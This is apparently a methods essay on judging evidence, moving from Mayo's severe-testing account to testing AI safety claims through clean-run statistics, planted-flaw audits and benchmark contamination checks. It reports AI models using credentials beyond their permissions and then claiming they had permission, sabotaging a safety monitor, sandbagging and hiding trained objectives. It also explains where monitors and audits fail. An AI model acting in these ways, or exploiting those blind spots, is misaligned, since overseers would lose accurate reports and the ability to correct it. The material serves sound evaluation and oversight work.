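Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, thinks that the dispute about who used which data misses the point. One of her examples is the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but their claims carried little weight because the news had already reported the explosion. Within a week, investigators had used an identification number on a piece of mangled steel from the wreckage to identify the man who rented the van that carried the bomb. The callers and the investigators had both used known facts to name someone. But the callers would have given their own names whoever had planted the bomb, whereas the number would hardly have led to this man if somebody else had rented the van.

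Mayo imagines a trial in which the prosecutor argues that the evidence fits the suspect so well because he did it, and the defence replies that it fits because the investigators built their theory around it. Mayo answers that both can be right, because they are explaining different things. The defence has explained why the investigators ended up with a theory that fits, but has not shown that they would have found one that fits so well if the suspect were innocent.

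Her general account applies the idea of severity to the method that produced the explanation. The same data can both suggest an explanation and support it if the method hardly ever produces false explanations. If the method would have produced the explanation whether or not it was true, the explanation's fit with the data is no evidence for it.

Mayo applies the same reasoning to Fresnel's wave theory of light. The theory accounted for the bands of light at the edge of a straight object's shadow, which were already known. Philosophers disagree about whether Fresnel built his theory to fit them, but Mayo thinks the answer doesn't matter. The theory matched 115 of Fresnel's 125 measurements to within 0.01 mm, and a badly wrong theory would have produced larger differences more often.

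### Collective amnesia and a heated mirror

An explanation that rescues a favoured theory from an inconvenient result deserves particular suspicion. Mayo compares two such rescues. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a giant comet had passed close to the earth in historical times and caused the disasters described in the Old Testament. When some peoples who kept good records at the time turned out to have recorded no such disasters, Velikovsky explained that they had suffered from collective amnesia. He inferred amnesia wherever records were missing, so his method could not have shown him that he was wrong. He would have reached the same conclusion about a people who had perfect memory and had seen no disaster.

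The other rescue concerns the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the sun to measure how much its gravity bends their light. One set of plates, taken at Sobral in Brazil, showed only about half the bending Einstein had predicted, close to the figure Newton's theory implied. The astronomers set these plates aside, arguing that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror in the instrument.

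The astronomers' method could have shown that the mirror was sound, even though they, like Velikovsky, used an awkward result to construct an explanation of why it did not count. According to Mayo, methods of data analysis that were well known in 1919 showed that the mirror had expanded unevenly. The star images were also blurred, which a distorted mirror would cause and a weaker bending of light would not. If the images had been sharp and the analysis had found no distortion, the astronomers could not have blamed the mirror. They could also show that the plates were ruined without assuming that Einstein was right.

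The astronomers might not have examined the mirror so closely if the plates had given Einstein's figure. That would be a good reason to apply the same checks to the plates that agreed with him, but it would not make the ruined plates usable. Similarly, a developer that can prove a logging fault recorded three unauthorised actions that never happened is entitled to remove them from its count.

Hitchcock and Sober raised an objection to Mayo's account that seems serious. In their example, which Mayo retells, the Egyptian queen Hatshepsut weighs a heart before a mummification. The scale reads 3 deben (a deben is about 3 ounces) and is very rarely wrong by more than 0.4 deben, so she infers that the heart weighs 3 deben, give or take 0.4. Because she infers whatever weight the scale shows, her method produces a hypothesis that fits the reading no matter what the heart weighs. This seems similar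 to Velikovsky's method, so if Mayo's account rules out his method, it seems to rule out all measurement too.

Mayo replies that the objection confuses the probability that a method will produce a hypothesis that fits the data with the probability that it will produce a false one. Both the queen's method and Velikovsky's are certain to produce a hypothesis that fits, but the queen's is unlikely to produce a false one. If the heart did not weigh about 3 deben, the scale would probably have shown something else. Velikovsky's method would produce a hypothesis that fits just as readily if the hypothesis were false. Statisticians rely on the same distinction when they calculate a 95% confidence interval. They always construct the interval from the data, yet it misses the true value only about 5% of the time.

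The reply is convincing for a scale, because anyone can check one with known weights. It is much harder to find out how often a way of explaining anomalies leads to false explanations. Mayo concedes that even in statistics there is often no general way to calculate how much reusing the data has weakened a test. An evaluator may only be able to say that an investigation would probably have exposed a particular mistake, without putting a number on that probability.

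### What a search costs

Searching for an explanation makes a false one easier to find. Mayo gives the example of a researcher who checks 20 factors for a link with some outcome and reports the one that passes the usual 5% significance test. If the factors are independent and none has a real effect, at least one will still pass about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

The effect is worse when wrong explanations fit easily. Return to the quiet week, and suppose that the evaluator had no particular suspicion about the search tool. She had a list of ten tools, and each is off in three weeks out of ten. If none of them has anything to do with the unauthorised actions, each still has a 0.3 chance of having been off in the quiet week. The chance that at least one was off is

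1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

(This assumes that the tools go off independently. The figure is lower if they tend to go off together.)

Suppose that before checking, she gave each tool a 2% chance of being the cause, or 20% for the ten together. Someone who hears only that she found a tool that was off should raise the 20% to no more than about 20.4%, because she would almost certainly have found one anyway. If she reports that she checked all ten and only the search tool was off, the probability that it was the cause rises from 2% to about 7%. That is still far below the 43% that the same log entry supported when she had independent reasons to suspect this tool.

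More quiet weeks would help more than a longer list of tools. The chance that at least one of the ten innocent tools was off in all of them would be 0.61 with two quiet weeks, 0.24 with three and 0.08 with four. Carrier proposes a related rule for scientific theories, under which we accept an explanation of a fact only if it also explains at least one other, independent fact.

A wide search can still be reliable if wrong answers rarely fit. Suppose a DNA profile matches the wrong person one time in a billion. Police who compare it with 10,000 innocent people will get a false match about once in 100,000 searches. They checked a thousand times as many candidates as the evaluator did, but their result is far more trustworthy.

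### Climate models and known data

Climate scientists cannot wait until 2100 to check a forecast for that year, so they judge a model largely by how well it reproduces the past. They also use past data to tune their models. For example, models represent clouds with simplified formulas, and some numbers in these formulas are hard to measure directly, so modellers choose values that help the model reproduce the observed climate. Philosophers disagree about whether data used to tune a model can also support it.

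Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl defend this double use. They argue that tuning is already a kind of hypothesis testing, since each setting of the adjustable numbers gives a different hypothesis and the data favour some over others. The data can also favour one tuned model over another. Suppose two models each have one adjustable number with ten possible values, all equally probable beforehand. In the first model, five values give the observed temperatures a probability of 0.4, and the other five make them practically impossible. In the second model, one value gives them a probability of 0.4, and the other nine make them practically impossible. After tuning, both models fit equally well. But averaged over the ten values, the probability of the observed temperatures is 0.20 in the first model and 0.04 in the second, so the data favour the first by five to one.

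This counts against the strictest form of Worrall's rule, under which data used to set an adjustable number can never support the core of a theory. The calculation also shows why he is right about creationism. The creation story could fit so many different patterns in the rocks that, with probability spread across all of them, the one we actually find was very improbable.

Mathias Frisch defends a weak preference for prediction in climate modeling. One reason for such a preference is that tuning can hide errors that cancel out. A model might exaggerate both the warming effect of carbon dioxide and the cooling effect of air pollution, and still reproduce twentieth-century temperatures very well. It would go wrong once the air became cleaner. A model that also succeeds on data not used in the tuning is less likely to have this problem, because errors that cancel in one set of conditions often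 do not cancel in another.

These positions can be reconciled. Steele and Werndl's calculation requires a list of the possible settings, how probable each setting was beforehand, and how probable the data are under each one. Someone who had all of this would have little need for Frisch's preference for success on unused data. Nobody has it for a large climate model or a language model, so success on unused data still provides some extra support.

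### Telling an explanation from an excuse

Before accepting an explanation of a known anomaly, an evaluator can ask:

- If the explanation were false, would the investigation probably have revealed this? Sharp star images would have cleared the mirror in 1919, but nothing could have shown Velikovsky that a people had kept its memory.
- How many other explanations did the investigators try, and how often would a wrong one have fitted?
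- How plausible was the explanation before anyone compared it with the anomaly?
- Did the investigators use the anomaly to fill in a missing detail? If they did, the anomaly may support that detail while giving little or no support to the general account behind it.
- Does a rival explanation account for the anomaly just as naturally?
- What else should be true if the explanation is right, and has anybody looked?
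- Would the investigators have checked so carefully if the result had suited them?

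## Stating the claim and measuring what the test could have caught

An evaluator can tell whether a test would have exposed a false claim only after someone has written down what would make the claim false. The running claim, that a model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary agent tasks, is too loose for this. Suppose the model opened a file it had no permission to read, then closed it without changing anything. People might disagree about whether this was an unauthorised action. They might also disagree about whether a task counts if a customer ran it on last month's version of the model.

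### Writing the claim down

A version that an evaluator can test specifies the system, the conditions, the behaviour and the rate. For example:

- System: version 7 of the model, with the instructions, tools and permission settings that business customers receive on 1 March.
- Conditions: tasks of any length that those customers give it in their own work, except in accounts they have opened for security testing.
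- Behaviour: using a credential, file, account or network address that neither the customer nor the customer's administrator has permitted, whether or not any harm follows.
- Rate: fewer than 1 task in 1,000, where a task with several such actions counts once.

The system includes more than the model, because supporting software can change what a model does, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. The words "whether or not any harm follows" mean that opening the file counts against the claim even if it caused no harm. They also make incidents harder to excuse, because the developer that set aside 9 of its 14 incidents would now have to point to the words in the claim that exclude them.

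A claim this precise no longer covers next month's version or customers with different tools. The developer can make further claims about those, but each needs its own evidence.

### Listing the ways it could be false

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They name three assumptions for an existing model: evaluators have thought of every way it could do harm, their test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and they have drawn out the model's full abilities. They doubt that anyone can currently justify these assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find ways to do harm that no human has considered.

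Those assumptions concern tests of what a model is able to do. For a claim about how often it does something, an evaluator can list the ways in which the claim could be false and ask what evidence would have shown each of them. A list for the running claim might begin like this:

| How the claim could be false | Evidence that would probably show it | Evidence that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
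| The model borrows credentials when it gets stuck | Tasks with a missing password | Tasks in which nothing goes wrong |
| It oversteps only after several hours of work | Logs of long customer tasks | A test made up of ten-minute tasks |
| It acts through a browser session that the task log does not cover | Network records kept out of the model's reach | The task log |
| It oversteps and then reports that it had permission | A comparison of its actions with the permission list | The model's own final report |
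| It oversteps only when it thinks nobody is testing it | Records of real use | Any test that it recognises |

A model that often oversteps in long tasks and lies about it could get a perfect score if the developer runs only ten-minute tasks and grades them by the model's final reports. The table makes this weakness clear in a way the score alone would not. Beside the claim, the developer should list any type of failure that its evidence would not have revealed.

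No list of causes of failure is complete. A random sample of real tasks partly makes up for this because it will include failures from unlisted causes, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It doesn't help with failures that leave no trace in anything the evaluator reads.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) builds a test around one item on a list. A university wants an algorithm that predicts which applicants would do well, but the algorithm might instead be predicting their gender or race. Coston compares the algorithm's error in predicting acceptable outcomes, such as later grades, with its error in predicting the forbidden one. An algorithm that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well is very unlikely to pass. In her admissions example, the algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. She treats a failure to pass as inconclusive,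 since a sound algorithm can also fail. She also warns that the test covers only one kind of fault. Similarly, evidence that a model leaves passwords alone is not evidence that it leaves its own logs alone.

### What a clean run is worth

Suppose an evaluator runs n tasks and detects no unauthorised action. How much this supports the claim depends on the model's true rate of unauthorised actions, p, and the probability, d, that the evaluator's method detects such an action when it happens.

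In any single task, the probability that the model oversteps and the method notices is d × p, so the probability of noticing nothing is 1 − dp. If the tasks are independent, the probability of noticing nothing in all n of them is

(1 − dp)^n.

The claim is false if p is 0.001 or higher, and a false claim is hardest to detect when p is exactly 0.001. At that value, if the method detects every unauthorised action, the probability of a clean run over 3,000 tasks is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. The test would therefore catch a model that breaks the claim at least 95% of the time, which makes it fairly severe. If the method detects only half of the unauthorised actions, the probability of a clean run rises to 0.9995^3,000, or about 0.22.

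| Probability of noticing an unauthorised action (d) | Chance of a clean run of 3,000 tasks if p = 0.001 | Tasks needed to bring that chance down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 3,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | about 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | about 6,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | about 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | about 30,000 |

The last column is close to 3/(dp), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 0.05 is the chance of a clean run if the model only just breaks the claim. It isn't the chance that the claim is false, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

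Requiring a run with no incidents can also fail good models. A model that oversteps in 1 task in 2,000 comfortably satisfies the claim, but even with a perfect method it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without an incident. Its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000 for that chance to reach 95%. An evaluator with more tasks can allow some incidents. If up to five unauthorised actions are allowed in about 10,500 tasks, a model that just breaks the claim still has only a 5% chance of passing, but the 1-in-2,000 model's chance rises to 57%.

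All of these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the evaluator made her 3,000 tasks by filling in each of 100 templates thirty times with different names and file types. If the model treats every version of a template alike, she effectively has 100 tasks, and a model that oversteps on 1 template in 1,000 has a 90% chance of a clean run. Pollanen (2026) makes a similar point in *The Certainty Bound* about scientific studies, which typically add less to one another when they share samples or test related hypotheses.

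The test tasks must also resemble those in deployment. Barnett and Thiergart observe that if a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security test, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real work does not come from that set. Suppose a fifth of customers' tasks last for hours, and the model oversteps in 1 in 100 of these. Its overall rate is then at least 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, yet a test with only short tasks could run indefinitely without finding a single overstep. Tasks that the model recognises as tests may also be a poor guide to deployment.

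The formula also assumes, less obviously, that d is about the same for every kind of unauthorised action. Suppose a grader always detects the use of another person's password but never detects a deleted log entry. If the two are equally common, d is 0.5 on average. The formula then gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million that a model taking unauthorised actions in 1 task in 1,000 would produce a clean run of 30,000 tasks. But the model could have deleted log entries in 1 task in 1,000 without the grader detecting any of them. Running more tasks makes up for a method that misses failures at random, but not for one that always misses the same kind.

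### Measuring what a method misses

Nobody can work out d from natural failures alone, because the failures a method missed don't appear in its results. Evaluators can instead estimate d by training a model to have a known fault, giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the auditors find it. Researchers call such a test model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

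For the running claim, the evaluator could train a copy of the model to use any credential it finds, run it until it has done so in 40 tasks, and mix the 40 records with several hundred from a sound model. If graders who don't know which is which flag 30 of the 40, her estimate of d is 0.75. The true value could be lower, because graders who notice only 60% of such actions would still flag 30 or more about 3.5% of the time. A cautious evaluator would therefore use 0.6 and need about 5,000 clean tasks instead of 4,000.

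Most published studies measure how often a whole investigation discovers that a model has a flaw. This figure can't replace d in the formula, because a method may be good at noticing a bad action in a single record and still produce a report that misses the flaw, as happened in an Anthropic experiment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one version deleted all the suspicious phrases from the lists the monitor searched for. An automated agent tested these three models and two harmless ones, generating about 2,100 transcripts.

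The agent's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But its overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour. A human researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. This is encouraging, but a process that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that they had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

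### What auditors have found

In Anthropic's best-known audit of this kind, in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit the scoring system used in its training and to hide that objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so even a precise rate would have applied only to that flaw.

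Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason to automate it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the same model to an AI investigator with tools for chatting with it, analysing data and examining its internals. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

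AuditBench is a much larger collection, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives AI researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous because a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe.

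The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many different texts for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had built the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

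At these rates, a single clean audit establishes little. Suppose an evaluator can reliably tell real finds from wrong guesses, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench. If an audit by conversation finds nothing, she should lower her estimate only to about 14%. If an audit with the best tool finds nothing, she could lower it to about 10%. If her model is like the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%, a clean audit would lower her estimate only to about 16%.

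Repeating the audit may not help much, because an average detection rate can hide large differences between flaws. One model in AuditBench was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific laws. Ordinary conversation exposed this in 1 run out of 16, and at that rate five independent runs would all miss it about 72% of the time. Two of the tools that use a second model exposed it in 15 runs out of 16. But more informative tools did not always lead to more flaws being found. Another model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems, and a tool that examines a model's internal workings picked up signals connected with programming contests. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to measure the whole process, including whoever interprets the tools' output.

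Tests with planted flaws also need to include sound models, because auditors could find every flaw by calling every model flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute over sandbagging, which means hiding one's real ability by underperforming. One team built models that did badly on certain tests unless given a password, along with harmless models that had distracting habits such as using double negatives. At first the auditors could not retrain the models, and they flagged all the harmless ones and missed a sandbagger. Training a model on a single correct answer brought every sandbagger up to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues consider ten models and one team of auditors too few to estimate a detection rate.

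### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The main objection to these studies is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this about their own models. Training a finished model on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of its internal workings, whereas an accidental flaw might be spread more widely.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then applied four tools that examine a model's internal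 workings. The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. The tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training, as a natural fault might arise, than when the researchers added it afterwards. They generally did far worse still on models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

This is good evidence that a find rate depends on how somebody built the flaw, but it doesn't show that planted flaws are always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can damage a model in ways that make its flaw harder to find. One published set of models uses a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. Its makers trained the models to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Retrained versions could still explain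 themselves, and auditors learned more from them. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from Szablewski's study. A tool that reads off a model's likely next words partway through its processing worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

Taylor and colleagues give reasons why sandbagging in their contest could have been harder or easier to catch than real sandbagging. They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not reason about it in writing, which may have made them harder to detect than a model that decides to sandbag. But a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance. An evaluator therefore can't safely treat the find rate for planted flaws as an upper or lower limit on the rate for real ones.

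She can still plant the same flaw in different ways and use the lowest find rate to work out how many tasks or audits she needs. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly recommend testing tools on many types of model, because nobody knows which type most resembles future models. She can also test her method on known faults that nobody planted. The automated agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and it also found natural ones that the company had described in Claude 4's system card, including a tendency for conversations to drift into "spiritual bliss". Such natural examples are a useful check, but they are probably easier to find than average, because somebody has already noticed them.

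Before counting misses, she should also check that the flaw is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied such a check to 13 models from AuditBench, with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to provoke it. It also had to do so clearly more often than an untouched model, by a margin of more than 20 percentage points after allowing for chance. Only 7 of the 13 met both conditions. If auditors find flaws in 5 of 13 models, their success rate seems to be 38%, but if only 7 models really have a flaw and the finds are all among those, it is 71%. (The untouched model in this check was Qwen3-14B, while AuditBench's main results come from versions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the check doesn't directly undermine them.)

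### Whether to register the claim in advance

A developer can register a claim by publishing a time-stamped document that fixes the claim, the tasks and the counting method before anyone sees the results. Researchers call this preregistration when they do it for a study, and they disagree about whether it improves the evidence.

The usual argument for preregistration concerns error rates. The 5% chance that a false claim passes holds only if the developer carries out the test as described. If staff can try several ways of counting and report the best one, a false claim will pass more often. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, attributes the most developed version of this argument to Daniël Lakens. Lakens argues that readers can compare the plan with the report to see whether choices made along the way have weakened the test. A vague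 plan reveals little, so Lakens and his colleagues would ideally have researchers register code that analyses the data and judges the result automatically.

Pollanen's work gives a way of putting numbers on the damage. He defines the leverage of a test as the probability of a positive result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of one if it is false. Suppose a true safety claim would pass 80% of the time and a false one 5%. The leverage is 16, and a pass would raise a 50% belief in the claim to 94%. If the developer tries ten independent ways of counting and reports any that gives a pass, a false claim passes 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10) and a true one almost always. The leverage drops to about 2.5, and the same pass should raise the 50% only to 71%. (Ten ways of counting the same tasks would overlap a good deal, so the real loss would be smaller.)

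Rubin accepts that preregistration may help readers assess severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how often a procedure would lead to error. He denies that it helps with severity in Popper's sense. Popper measured the severity of a test by how much more probable the evidence is with the hypothesis than without it:

severity = P(evidence given hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(evidence given background knowledge).

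If a clean run has a 10% chance given background knowledge alone and an 80% chance given the safety claim, the test's severity is the ratio of the two, which is 8. This ratio doesn't depend on when the developer wrote its plan or how many other analyses it tried. Popper asked for sincere attempts at refutation, by which he meant testing risky predictions that conflict with an accepted rival theory. He was not worried about a scientist's private bias, because he expected other scientists to attack the result.

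This part of Rubin's case seems right about Popper but has limited force for safety claims. The running example is a claim about a frequency, and the formula for a clean run gives the error rate of a procedure, so the relevant sense of severity is Mayo's. Popper's account also requires critics who can repeat a test or examine its data, but outsiders could test only about half of the claims Moshood and colleagues found in system cards, and few can see a developer's logs.

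Rubin's other argument also applies to Mayo's account. Defenders of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", and let researchers depart from the plan when the data justify it. Suppose a developer registers a test of 3,000 tasks, then reasonably excludes 200 because a server crashed. A procedure's error rate depends on what would happen if it were repeated many times, and nobody knows what other reasonable exclusions the developer would have made if the data had been different. Rubin concludes that a procedure which permits such changes has an unknown error rate, and that registering it does not make its severity any clearer.

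The developer can answer much of this objection by publishing two counts, one exactly as registered and one with the changes. The registered count keeps its known error rate, at least if the developer had committed to reporting it whatever the result. If both counts support the claim, the claim doesn't depend on the exclusions. If only the amended count does, readers know that the claim depends on excluding 200 crashed tasks and can ask to see them. Without a registered plan, they might never learn about the other count.

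Some researchers already separate planned analyses from later ones. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines how checks on AI benchmarks can go wrong, registered its plan before its researchers discovered some of the failures it describes. It labels the analyses that followed those discoveries exploratory, so readers know to treat them as suggestions that need a further test.

A developer should register its planted-flaw trial along with the claim. Otherwise it could try several tools and several ways of building the flawed models, then report only the highest detection rate. If this raised the reported detection rate, d, from 0.25 to 0.5, the developer would appear to need only about 6,000 clean tasks instead of about 12,000, even though its method was no better at detecting unauthorised actions.

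## Checking whether test items have leaked or been tuned against

The calculation for a clean run assumes that the model treats a test task as it would treat a new one. Suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 tasks were in the model's training data, along with the right way to handle them, and that the model now handles all of those correctly. Only the other 600 tasks can show how it behaves on new ones. A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1 new task in 1,000 would then have about a 55% chance of a clean run, instead of the 5% the evaluator calculated.

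Test items are not the only thing that can leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a model can get a score it hasn't earned:

- The items themselves reach the training data, in the original words or in others.
- The documents on which somebody based the items reach it.
- The test asks for a forecast, and the model has already learned what happened.
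- The items are new, but the model has seen the same pattern so often that it can skip the reasoning.
- The model finds the answers during the test, in a leftover file or on the web.

Keeping the test secret prevents only the first of these. For example, if an evaluator bases secret tasks on published incident reports, the model may have been trained on those reports.

Angulo and colleagues add that earlier exposure is a problem only if it lets a model score well without the ability being tested. This matters for safety tests because developers should train models on many examples of leaving other people's passwords alone. Such training does not invalidate the evidence if the model also behaves well in situations unlike the examples.

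### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for test items. Few outsiders have that access, but some developers publish their data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried to remove test items. One of its training sets still contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results. (They have since corrected the error.)

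A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, so Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for differently worded training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item. For each item, they used software to retrieve the training texts closest in meaning, then had a language model judge the matches. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in one coding test and for every problem in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A developer that says it has removed test items from its data may have removed only the copies that kept the original wording.

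Public discussion of a test is even harder to find. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain in the data after developers remove the questions. For example, the forum thread about the administrator's password might not quote the task.

Finding a leaked item doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that one small open model did about 4 points better on items with exact matches in its training data, but those items may have been easier anyway. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem by controlling what each model saw. Singh invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and only a private record determined which answer was right. Two copies of each model were trained, one with the records for half of the tasks and the other with the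 rest. Without the records, the models got about 25% right, the same as guessing. With the records, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. These figures are good evidence that leaks raise scores, but an evaluator can't subtract them from the score on another test, because the effect varied threefold across just two models and two kinds of task.

Developers could measure how much leaked test items raise their own models' scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they plant known test items in the training data, see how much better the model does on them, and correct its other scores accordingly. The method worked well in simulations, but these covered only exact copies of test items.

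### Testing the model's memory

Most outside evaluators can only question the model. They can start by checking whether it can reproduce the test's marker string, a unique sequence of characters placed in the test's files so that developers can filter pages containing the test out of their training data. If the model can reproduce the marker, it has almost certainly trained on a page that contained it. A model that can't may still have trained on material from the test, because people who describe a task on a forum usually leave the marker out, and a model may be unable to reproduce a marker it trained on.

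An evaluator can also check whether the model recites test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports this check on four base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved items and a new question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same tests, one of them with the original misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their official solutions. Since these items were not in the prompt, exposure in training is by far the best explanation.

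Failure to recite an item is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it. The same model reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, an extended version of the same test. The researchers counted only complete, word-for-word matches, so the rate was probably low because the solutions in HumanEval+ are written differently.

Other methods look for subtler traces, such as unusual confidence about a text the model has seen before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half the questions in six tests and checked whether ten detection methods could tell the halves apart. Given one leaked question and one unleaked question, the best method identified the leaked one about 89% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). All ten methods did worse after the model went through some reinforcement learning, in which it learns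 from rewards, though it kept much of its unfair advantage. When the leaked questions entered in the last step of training, nearly all the methods performed close to chance. Most recent models go through reinforcement learning, so if these methods find no leak, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

The evidence is stronger when a model states something it could not have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, listed four vocal ranges as if they were in its instructions. They were not, but the hidden grading program checked for exactly those ranges. A musician might have guessed something close, so this case is not conclusive. But an automated judge found that the model had stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63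 for its predecessor.

Evaluators can build a check for leaked answers into a test when they write it. Suppose they include 20 tasks in which the model must report a missing permission to one of four equally suitable people, and for each task they pick one of the four at random as the answer in the key. A model that has never seen the key should choose that person about 5 times, and has only about a 1.4% chance of doing so 10 or more times. The evaluators would leave these answers out of the safety score. This check would detect a leaked answer key but not a forum thread that described the other tasks.

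### Comparing old items with new ones

Test items written after a model's training data ends can't have leaked into that data. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 easily solved problems from programming contests held before September 2021 but struggled with later ones. Such a drop suggests that the older problems leaked, but the newer problems may have been harder. A developer may also continue training a model on material newer than its stated cut-off date.

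A better comparison uses a matched set, in which somebody writes new items to the same specification as the old ones. Suppose a model behaves safely on 480 of 500 old items (96%) and on 182 of 200 new ones (91%). The gap is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be trivial or very large. Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller set. With 500 new items and the same percentages, the interval would be 2.0 to 8.0.

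The model fails on 9% of the new items and 4% of the old ones, so a gap of 5 points means its failure rate is more than twice as high on the new items. Detecting a gap takes far more items when failures are rare. If a leak had reduced unauthorised actions on the old tasks from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, an evaluator would need roughly 9,000 tasks in each set for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

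The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Suppose no item has leaked, and the model behaves safely on 97% of easy items and 85% of hard ones, which offer a strong temptation to behave unsafely. If a tenth of the old items and half of the new ones are hard, the model will score 95.8% on the old set and 91% on the new one. Nobody could distinguish this gap from the one in the example from the scores alone.

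The same doubt applies to a result in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and then on versions with changed requirements or starting code. One model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and the other's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have learned the original tasks too well, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

The most reliable way to get two equally hard sets is to write all the items together and choose at random which ones to hold back. If the old set is already public, the evaluator can run both sets on a model trained before the old set came out. If that model also scores about 5 points lower on the new set, the new items are probably harder. This check can mislead, because items that are hard for an older model may be easy for a newer one.

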